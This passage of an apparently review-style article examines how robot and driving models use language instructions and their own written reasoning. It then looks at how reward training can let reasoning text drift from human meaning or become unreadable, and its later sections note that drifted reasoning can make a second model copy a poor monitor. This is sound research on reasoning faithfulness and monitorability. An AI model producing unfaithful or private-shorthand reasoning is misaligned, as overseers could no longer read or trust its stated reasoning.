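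Next they estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action, using the network's attention, the mechanism that lets one part of the network draw on information from another. For π0.5, the instruction accounted for 26–28% of the total on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. Images and the robot's own position accounted for most of the rest.

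These shares are a poor guide to influence, though, because a small contribution can apparently still decide what the robot does. Giving π0.5 a random sentence cut its success by about a third on both LIBERO's Object tasks and RoboTwin, even though the measured share was about fifteen times larger on LIBERO.

In one example, when the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce both times. Fine-tuning may help explain this. Before π0.5 was fine-tuned on the robot tasks, its internal representations of instructions clustered by the object named. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. This would be expected if the scene predicted the action better than the named object did in the training data, but Jiang and colleagues say that none of these analyses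 establishes a cause.

Changing the attention and watching the behaviour is a more direct test. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Sight*, fine-tuned π0.5 on two-armed tasks with instructions that specified the arm and the object, and added a loss that directed the network's attention towards both. Adding this loss raised average success by 11.5 percentage points over training with the same instructions alone. Some of that gain could come from better aim rather than from following the instructions more closely. With two extra bottles as distractors, the full method reached only 16% success, up from 8% with standard training.

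### Opposed instructions for driving models

A car that always turns left will obey half the instructions at a junction where passengers ask equally often for left and straight on, even though it ignores them. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests driving models on pairs of opposed instructions that are both feasible from the same starting scene. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure on the two instructions, the individual score is the average of (s₁ + s₂)/2 over all pairs, and the paired score is the average of s₁ × s₂. The car that always turns left gets an individual score of 50% and a paired score of 0%.

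The main test used 64 pairs in the driving simulator CARLA, with three phrasings of each instruction. All six main systems had low success rates on individual drives. LMDrive had the highest, at 12.2%, but never completed both drives in a pair. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed both in 2 of 192 attempts. Across the six systems, 93.2% of successful drives were in pairs where the other drive failed.

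You et al. present that figure as evidence of weak control by language, but low scores alone would produce a similar figure. If the two drives in each pair succeeded independently at each system's own rate, about 91% of successful drives would still be paired with a failed one. The test mainly shows that the systems rarely met its strict standard for completing any instruction.

The comparison of planned paths is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the models succeed. It used 441 pairs of instructions on recorded real drives, and changing the instruction barely changed the paths that four models planned. The planned paths for the two instructions were on average only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart, less than a tenth of the average 3.96 metres between the two reference paths.

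Ordinary driving scores would not reveal a failure to follow instructions. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for driving, yet completed none of the 30 pairs. In one pair, a passenger asked it to change to the left lane, but it stayed in its lane and still got the maximum driving score, which measures progress along a reference path.

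### Instructions about how to move

So far the instructions have said what to do. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, asked whether policies also use instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp a carrot. They collected failed attempts by five policies in simulation and had a vision-language model watch each failure and write a correction. A manual check found that 44 of 50 sampled corrections fitted what had gone wrong. Each failed attempt then ran again from the same start, with one change:

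| Change | Success, three general policies | Success, two policies built to follow instructions better |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, no correction | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correction added | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Correction added with its advice reversed | 11.8% | 3.4% |

The first row is an unfair comparison because the corrected attempts reused the original random seed, which made them more likely to repeat the original mistake. The other two rows differ only in the advice. Good advice did little better than the opposite advice, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five policies.

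Park and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the training data, where one sentence such as "put the carrot on the plate" describes a whole recording in which the arm reaches, grasps and lifts. They had a language model write a separate sentence for each stage, about six per recording, and retrained the five policies with these sentences. They then gave each policy a correction and its opposite, such as moving left and moving right, and compared the two movements. The movements differed in the correct direction in about 84% of cases, compared with 53% for policies trained equally long on the original sentences and 50% expected by chance.

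Following movement directions did not reliably make the robots succeed more often, and the ability did not extend to other kinds of advice. In a further test, a robot could complete the task in two ways, and only the instruction specified which was wanted. When the retrained policies picked up the carrot, they held it by the requested end 35% of the time. When they put a spoon on a towel, it was on the requested half 44% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. When an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot and the instruction identified the open side, every successful attempt went straight over the barrier. The added sentences had mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned ends, halves or sides to approach from. RT-H and the Steerable Policies could follow phrases like "move left" because their training data contained many of them.

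### What people leave unsaid

People rarely give robots such detailed instructions unprompted. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked how they would tell another person to do them. For tasks with a single movement, the instructions averaged 9.1 words and mentioned 95% of the actions, objects and destinations involved. For tasks with three or more movements, they averaged 15.8 words and mentioned 74%. They described only about a fifth as many separate steps as the task needed, because people combined steps in instructions like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin".

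Xu and Wu then tested three policies on 120 simulated tasks, varying which details the instructions left out. π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instructions stated every action, object and destination. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell on the same tasks when the instructions were less explicit.

| Instruction | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the object or place without naming it | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 2.8 |
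| Gives the result instead of the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
| Groups several movements together | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Describes a whole set of objects | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
| Leaves out objects and destinations | none | 11.1 |
| Gives only the purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 15.2 |

Xu and Wu conclude that policies do well with descriptions they can resolve by looking, and badly when they have to work out the goal or the steps. The conclusion about goals and steps is well supported. The one about descriptions is harder to establish, because a policy that ignores the description "yellow fruit" can still succeed if the scene suggests the banana. Even when the instruction named no objects or destinations, π0.5 succeeded 26.9% of the time, so it must often have inferred them from the scene.

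Some of the missing information also could not be inferred. Someone who hears "I want to clear the table" might reasonably ask where everything should go, but the policy in these tests had to match one intended result without asking.

Even with complete instructions, π0.5 failed 62% of the time, a larger loss than missing information caused. Xu and Wu call this an execution gap, as opposed to the information gap in the table. They gave the policies complete instructions for tasks with several steps, either all at once or one step at a time. Giving π0-FAST one step at a time raised its success rate from 8.2% to 19.5%. Moving the arm back to its starting position before each new step added another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for the world action model Cosmos3-Edge. These changes added no information about the task, but they brought each command closer to the training conditions, which were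 mostly short commands given to an arm in a familiar position.

### Making the words count

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, leaves the trained policy as it is and exaggerates whatever effect the instruction has. At each step it computes one action with the instruction and one without, and combines them:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the scene alone would move the arm 10 cm to the right, towards the familiar object, and the instruction reduces this to 2 cm. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the movement is 10 − 1.5 × 8 = −2, or 2 cm to the left. If the instruction makes no difference to the action, the two terms in brackets cancel and no value of ω will help. A large ω also makes the movements less accurate.

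The method works best when a separate model, trained without instructions, supplies a_without. On LIBERO-CF it raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut the share of trials in which π0.5 did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, though π0.5 still did the old task more often than the instructed one. OpenVLA-OFT, which had responded least to language, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. When asked for the left cup in the row of identical cups, the real robot still took the middle one in 7 of 10 trials.

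LangForce changes the training instead. Its objective adds a term based on

log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

which is high when someone who saw the scene and the action could guess the instruction better than from the scene alone. If a bowl could equally well go in a drawer or on a stove, the second probability is 0.5. A movement that raises the first to 0.9 earns ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, while a movement that would be the same for either instruction earns nothing. But if the scene allows only one instruction, both probabilities are 1 and the term is zero whatever the robot does. Even in its ideal form, then, the objective cannot supply a contrast that the data lacks. The actual implementation is also looser than the formula, because it computes the first probability from a summary of the action that the network forms before it has processed the instruction.

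LangForce still raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in the unfamiliar simulated setting mentioned earlier and from 47.8% to 52.6% in RoboCasa, although Lian and colleagues had shown that instructions hardly matter in RoboCasa. A real-robot test with four vegetables is more relevant, because all four were in the training data for the same scene. Success there rose from 59.2% to 80.8%, though these rates don't separate picking up the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one. In Park and colleagues' study, where LangForce was one of two instruction-following policies, adding an instruction for each next step lowered its success from 73.6% to 56.9%. Whatever it had learned about following task instructions therefore did not carry over to step-by-step instructions.

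The most direct remedy is data in which the same scene calls for different actions. Fang and colleagues tried adding one or two demonstrations of each alternative task to the 20 of the main one. Adding up their results for four alternative tasks gives these successes out of 40 trials:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
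| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Adding two demonstrations per task helped more than guidance alone, and combining them helped most. The numbers are small, and someone has to know in advance which alternatives people will ask for.

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated the alternatives automatically from existing recordings. When a recording shows a wheeled robot driving straight down a walkway, a vision-language model suggests something else the robot could have done, such as "turn right at the orange table", and a simple command such as "turn right". A small policy trained on these simple commands then produces the movement. Training on these additions raised success on navigation instructions by 27 percentage points, to about double the rate without them, with a similar gain for a robot arm among distracting objects. The new movements are short, and no robot carried them out, so the data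 contains no images of what would have happened next. For navigation, they are also limited to what six basic commands can express, including turning, going forward and stopping.

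## Whether written reasoning keeps its meaning and governs action

Some robot policies write out their reasoning before they move, for example by naming the objects in view, the next step and the movement it needs. This text is latent language, because the model writes it for itself and then acts on it. With g for the instruction, o for the observation, z for the reasoning and a for the action, the policy is

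π(a,z|o,g) = π(z|o,g) × π(a|o,g,z)

The first factor corresponds to an instructor and the second to an executor. The second factor also depends on the camera images and the instruction, so the model could choose its action without using the text. Reward training could also produce text that drives the action but doesn't mean what a reader would think it means.

### Correcting a robot's reasoning

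*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes new reasoning before every ten actions, acts on that reasoning. The tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share one scene, so the images don't reveal which task to do. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, with changes such as "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". Success always meant completing the original task.

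| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying the correct reasoning alongside the same wrong instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains of 10 to 87 points across all ten tasks. Only the reasoning still named the right goal, so the actions must have depended on it.

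Before running this test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. The wrong instruction probably still affected the actions directly, but the conflict between the two texts or the way the researchers inserted the reasoning could also have lowered success.

Swapping names only in the reasoning lowered performance by 20.8 points. This may understate how closely the robot follows its reasoning, because most of the substituted names referred to objects that weren't in the scene. In three of five recorded attempts to turn on the stove, the reasoning named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk) and the robot still succeeded. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, once ending with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese," and the robot moved toward the cream cheese, which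 was on the table.

The same swap lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points on the other three LIBERO sets, where models can infer more of the task from the scene. Results also differ between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a policy called GraspVLA received reasoning that didn't match its instructions. It did the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never did the one in the instructions. In another test they cite, people corrected a robot's written reasoning once per attempt, which raised success on the test's hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

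### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action. They compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version planned a path closer to a human driver's.

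Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, so the improvement didn't always come from better reasoning. Nobody changed the explanation to see whether the path would change too, so these results don't show whether the path depended on it.

Foutter and colleagues use a stricter definition of faithfulness than Trinh and colleagues needed. In their definition, the scene leads to a description, the description to a justification, the justification to a manoeuvre such as "yield", and the manoeuvre to a path. Each step may depend only on the one before it. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images must have no other way to keep it in its lane. A useful driving model is unlikely to meet this definition fully, since the word "yield" doesn't specify how hard to brake.

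Testing this during training would require editing the text repeatedly, so they checked consistency instead. They trained a model called Pinocchio to judge whether five pairs fit together, such as the scene and its description, or the justification and the path, and used its judgements as an extra reward. With this reward, all five pairs fitted in 61.4% of about 20,000 unseen German driving scenes, compared with 43.4% after training on path error alone, but the path error was about 4% larger. Google's Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also judged these results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's standards.

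Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of faithfulness requires consistency but that consistency does not prove it. A model could work out a path from the images alone and then write an explanation that happens to match. They also edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. The explanation and the path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to show a reliable difference.

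A more direct comparison with the robot arm comes from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning of four driving models, for example changing "Nudge left" to "Nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. A model might react to any new wording, so they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase:

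effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the distance between two paths. Changing the meaning moved the paths only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes far more information than a sentence contains, so some difference was to be expected. But Manalu and colleagues still conclude that the text is only weakly tied to the driving.

Trinh et al. and Manalu et al. both edited the text directly, so their methods alone probably don't explain the different results. The results more likely differ because the text adds more information in one case than in the other. In LIBERO-Goal, the task has to be stated in text, and when the instruction was wrong, only the reasoning stated it correctly. In driving, the images already show the road, the traffic and the stopped truck, so the model's explanation mostly repeats them. The small effects on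 the other LIBERO sets fit this account, although differences between the models could also matter.

The findings of Trinh and colleagues are also compatible with those of Foutter and colleagues, because a text can strongly influence an action without fully explaining why the model chose it.

### Choosing actions that fit the plan

A robot can also write the right plan and then do something else. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the paper's model always wrote correct plans, so most failures came from the movements.

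Their method, SEAL, leaves the model unchanged and checks its actions before the robot carries them out. For each step of the plan, the model proposes ten sequences of actions, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o compares each predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. If each sequence had a 30% chance of achieving the step, at least one of the ten would do so 97% of the time. Checking would not help if the model never proposed a suitable sequence.

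SEAL succeeded on 94–97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it outperformed the other methods by up to 15%. When the researchers changed the background and camera viewpoint, it completed 45% of tasks, well ahead of the next-best method.

These tests predicted outcomes with a copy of the simulator the robot worked in. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, whose predictions could be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, particularly about fine contact between the gripper and an object. SEAL checks actions only against the plan, so if the plan names the wrong object, SEAL makes the robot more likely to fetch it.

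### Which text helps a robot

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested which kinds of reasoning improve a robot's performance by training the same model to write different kinds of text before acting. Without reasoning, the model completed 19.0% of tasks in VLABench, a difficult simulated benchmark.

| What the model wrote before acting | Change in success, points |
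|---|---|
| The goal | −1.2 |
| General reasoning | −1.0 |
| The next movement | +4.1 |
| Points along the gripper's path | +4.8 |
| The next movement and general reasoning | +5.2 |
| All eight kinds of text and coordinates | +8.2 |

Describing the goal or the plan did not help by itself. The text that helped was closer to the movements, like the short phrases in RT-H. General reasoning may have added a small gain of about one point once the model also described its movements.

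Wrong labels could also harm performance. When the researchers first trained the model on automatically labelled recordings, including object positions lowered success by 6.1 points. Adding more labelled datasets eventually made the model worse, because errors in the reasoning could carry over into the actions that followed.

Their final model, ERVLA, learns from reasoning text but can act without writing any. In training, they randomly left the reasoning out of some examples. ERVLA succeeded on 86.9% of tasks in a harder version of LIBERO, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning text. As with the image captions in Mu and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit seems to come from how the text shapes the network during training. But when the robot acts without writing, a person has no reasoning to read or correct.

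Writing out reasoning also takes time. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured about five seconds per step for a robot model that wrote its full reasoning each time. About 92% of its plan text stayed the same from one step to the next, so they reused old text and updated it in the background. This cut the delay to 0.7 seconds, and average success rose from 70.3% to 77.5%. But the robot could then act on slightly outdated text, which may be why its success rate on tasks with varied object layouts was 75%, compared with 83% when it waited for the new text.

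### Rewarding only the answer

The robot models above learned to write their reasoning mainly by copying examples. Many language models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model receives a problem x, writes reasoning z and gives an answer y. A program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If y* is the correct answer, the expected reward is

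R = Σ_z π(z|x) × π(y*|x,z)

averaged over problems. This has the same form as the latent language policy in MiniRTS, with the reasoning in place of the message, and it likewise doesn't require words to keep their usual meaning.

The reward doesn't require the model to use its reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether the model uses it by cutting the reasoning short at each point and making the model answer immediately. If the model is as likely to give its final answer before writing any reasoning as after writing all of it, the reasoning scores near zero for causal importance. They also had a second model guess the answer from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. When the two guesses agreed, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

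Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle lowered the causal importance of its reasoning on 19 of them and the sufficiency of its reasoning on 17. On puzzles where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Both scores rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Reward training therefore seems to make written reasoning matter mainly when the model needs it to solve the problem.

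Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a small set of good written solutions before RLVR. The other was to add the two scores to the reward, which improved the reasoning and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR.

### How far the reward lets language drift

Sullivan and Koller studied what can happen to the meaning of the text. They measure language drift by how far the model's outputs have moved from what people would write:

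LD(π) = E_x Σ P(z,y|x) ln[P(z,y|x) / π(z,y|x)]

where P is the probability that a person would write reasoning z and answer y, and the sum covers all possible texts and answers. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. It grows without limit as the model's probability of producing something people write approaches zero.

Their first theorem is that RLVR allows unlimited drift, whatever the starting model and the problems. The proof imagines a model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. It then mixes this model with the starting one:

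πₙ = (1/(n+1)) × π₀ + (n/(n+1)) × π_strange

As n grows, the reward rises, but human-like reasoning becomes rarer. With n = 99, the starting model contributes 1% of the mixture, which adds about ln 100, or 4.6, to the drift. With n = 9,999, the increase is about 9.2. This shows that the reward allows such an outcome, but not that training is likely to produce it. The imagined model can give the right answer after any text, while a real one may need to write out useful steps first.

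The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written solutions, keeps drift below a fixed limit. The model has to predict the reasoning as well as the answer, so it does badly if its writing no longer resembles the examples. The limit depends on the starting model and the examples, and it could be high. Sullivan and Koller point out that some fine-tuned models could drift further than some models trained with RLVR.

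Their third theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the reward. The best possible model always gives the right answer, so it has zero probability of giving the wrong answers that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite. Whatever the limit, a model that drifts slightly further can get slightly more reward.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because their measure treats every departure from human writing alike. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 60% of the time and make a mistake in the other 40%, always in plain English. A model that writes only their correct solutions in 99% of attempts, and their mistakes in the rest, has a drift of

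0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.2

If the model writes the correct solutions 99.99% of the time, the drift rises to about 3.0, even though it still writes entirely in ordinary English. A model can therefore drift by making fewer mistakes as well as by using words differently.

Sullivan and Koller give a different example, a problem so hard that people almost always reason wrongly about it. If a model kept writing people's faulty reasoning but gave the right answer, it would have to be using the words in a new way. But the model could instead learn to write correct reasoning in plain English. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem in experiments.

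### Drift on unfamiliar problems

Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly on problems that are new to a model. When a model already solves a problem in some attempts, reward can make those attempts more common. Otherwise, the model has to discover new behaviour, and it may start using words in new ways as it does.

They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, and ran each combination five times. To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other models guess the answer from what remained, without seeing the problem. The last column compares these guesses across all ten points. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning.

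| Model | Correct before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The first column includes cases where a model gave the right answer but then went on to invent more problems. Qwen did this often, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and only their reasoning became harder to follow. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave nearly the same results.

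This fits the prediction, but Qwen is the only model for which the problems were familiar, and it differs from the others in many ways. The readability test is also indirect, because a model that leaves the decisive calculation until late in its text will score worse even if it uses every word normally.

The printed examples show changes in meaning more directly. In one problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer, who charges $100 with a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", although $100 was the price of the grooming. It still gave the correct answer of $70. A test of fluency would not catch this mistake, just as it would not catch "punk" used for "child" in the translation experiments.

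Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used this text. They replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning for another problem, which lowered the probability of the original answer in every model. The text could therefore affect the answer even where its meaning had drifted. This means that a test showing that text affects behaviour, like the one on DeepThinkVLA, cannot by itself show that the words keep their usual meaning.

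They then had each model read reasoning from other training runs of the same model. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with RLVR understood each other's reasoning less well than fine-tuned models did, so their reasoning seems to have drifted in different directions across runs. A second copy of a model, trained on the same problems, may therefore be a poor monitor of the first.

### Unreadable text in deployed models

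Sullivan and Koller use these results to explain strange text in much larger models. During a coding task in an evaluation by the research group METR, the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 included fragments such as "Ear illusions". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained with RLVR, switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the switching made its text more readable but worsened its performance.

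Unreadable reasoning can still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that removing unreadable passages from reasoning considerably lowered performance. They argue that the most advanced models have to train on problems they can't yet solve, where drift should be greatest.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Their own models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the text never became as hard to read as GPT-5's. Yu and colleagues also raised the sufficiency of the reasoning without losing accuracy, though only in small models and on problems those models could learn. Drift on new problems is therefore one likely cause of unreadable reasoning, but these experiments don't show how much it contributes.

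### What the signalling game adds

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* gives exact conditions for drift in its two-button game, where training inverts the meanings only if the two agents' starting values add up to less than 1. The theorems about RLVR show only what is possible. The first theorem applies from any starting point because it covers only whether the reward would permit drift, not whether training would lead to it.

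The two results agree on one point. In the game, the probability of success is

½ + 2(θ_I − ½)(θ_E − ½)

If the executor starts above ½, its words can become inverted only if the instructor starts far enough below ½. That makes the second term negative, so the pair's initial success rate must be below 50%. Starting below 50% does not always lead to drift, since initial values of 0.7 and 0.4 give a success rate of 46% but add up to more than 1. Still, as in the GSM8K experiments, the risk is greatest when the agents cannot yet do the task.

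In the game, adding a second, conflicting task preserved the meanings of messages because both instructors had to use the same executor, which received only their messages. A reasoning model receives the problem as well as its own text, so it could learn to interpret the same phrase differently in different kinds of problem. Training on many tasks may still help in practice, but the first RLVR theorem holds for any mixture of problems.

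### What a penalty can hold in place

Developers often limit drift by penalising the model for moving away from its starting version. Training then maximises

E[R] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the model's own outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in the drawer experiments, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^{R/β} and rescales the total to 1. All correct outputs have the same reward, so their relative frequencies stay the same.

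Suppose a model initially solves a problem with ordinary text in 1% of attempts and with a private shorthand in 0.1%. Training with β = 0.1 raises these rates to 90.5% and 9.1%. Ordinary solutions are still ten times as common, so the penalty has kept the shorthand from replacing ordinary text, but the shorthand now appears in about one attempt in eleven instead of one in a thousand.

If the starting model solves a harder problem once in a million attempts, training with the same penalty (β = 0.1) raises its success rate to only about 2%. Reaching 90% would require lowering β to about 0.06, which would also loosen the penalty on every other change in the model's language. A penalty could therefore be least useful on the unfamiliar problems where Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift.

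Their third theorem does not rule out perfect performance under this kind of penalty. Their measure becomes infinite when a model stops making mistakes that people make. The usual penalty is computed only on what the trained model writes, so dropping those mistakes adds only a limited amount to it. In the example with the private shorthand, a model that always gave one of the starting model's correct solutions would have a KL of −ln 0.011, or about 4.5.

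A penalty also compares probabilities rather than meanings. It can discourage strange words and, if it covers the answer, an unusual answer after familiar reasoning. But it does not check the text against the facts of the problem. A sentence such as "The cost of the dog is $100" may be quite likely under the starting model and so receive little penalty, whether or not it is true. If the starting model already misuses a word, the penalty helps preserve the mistake.
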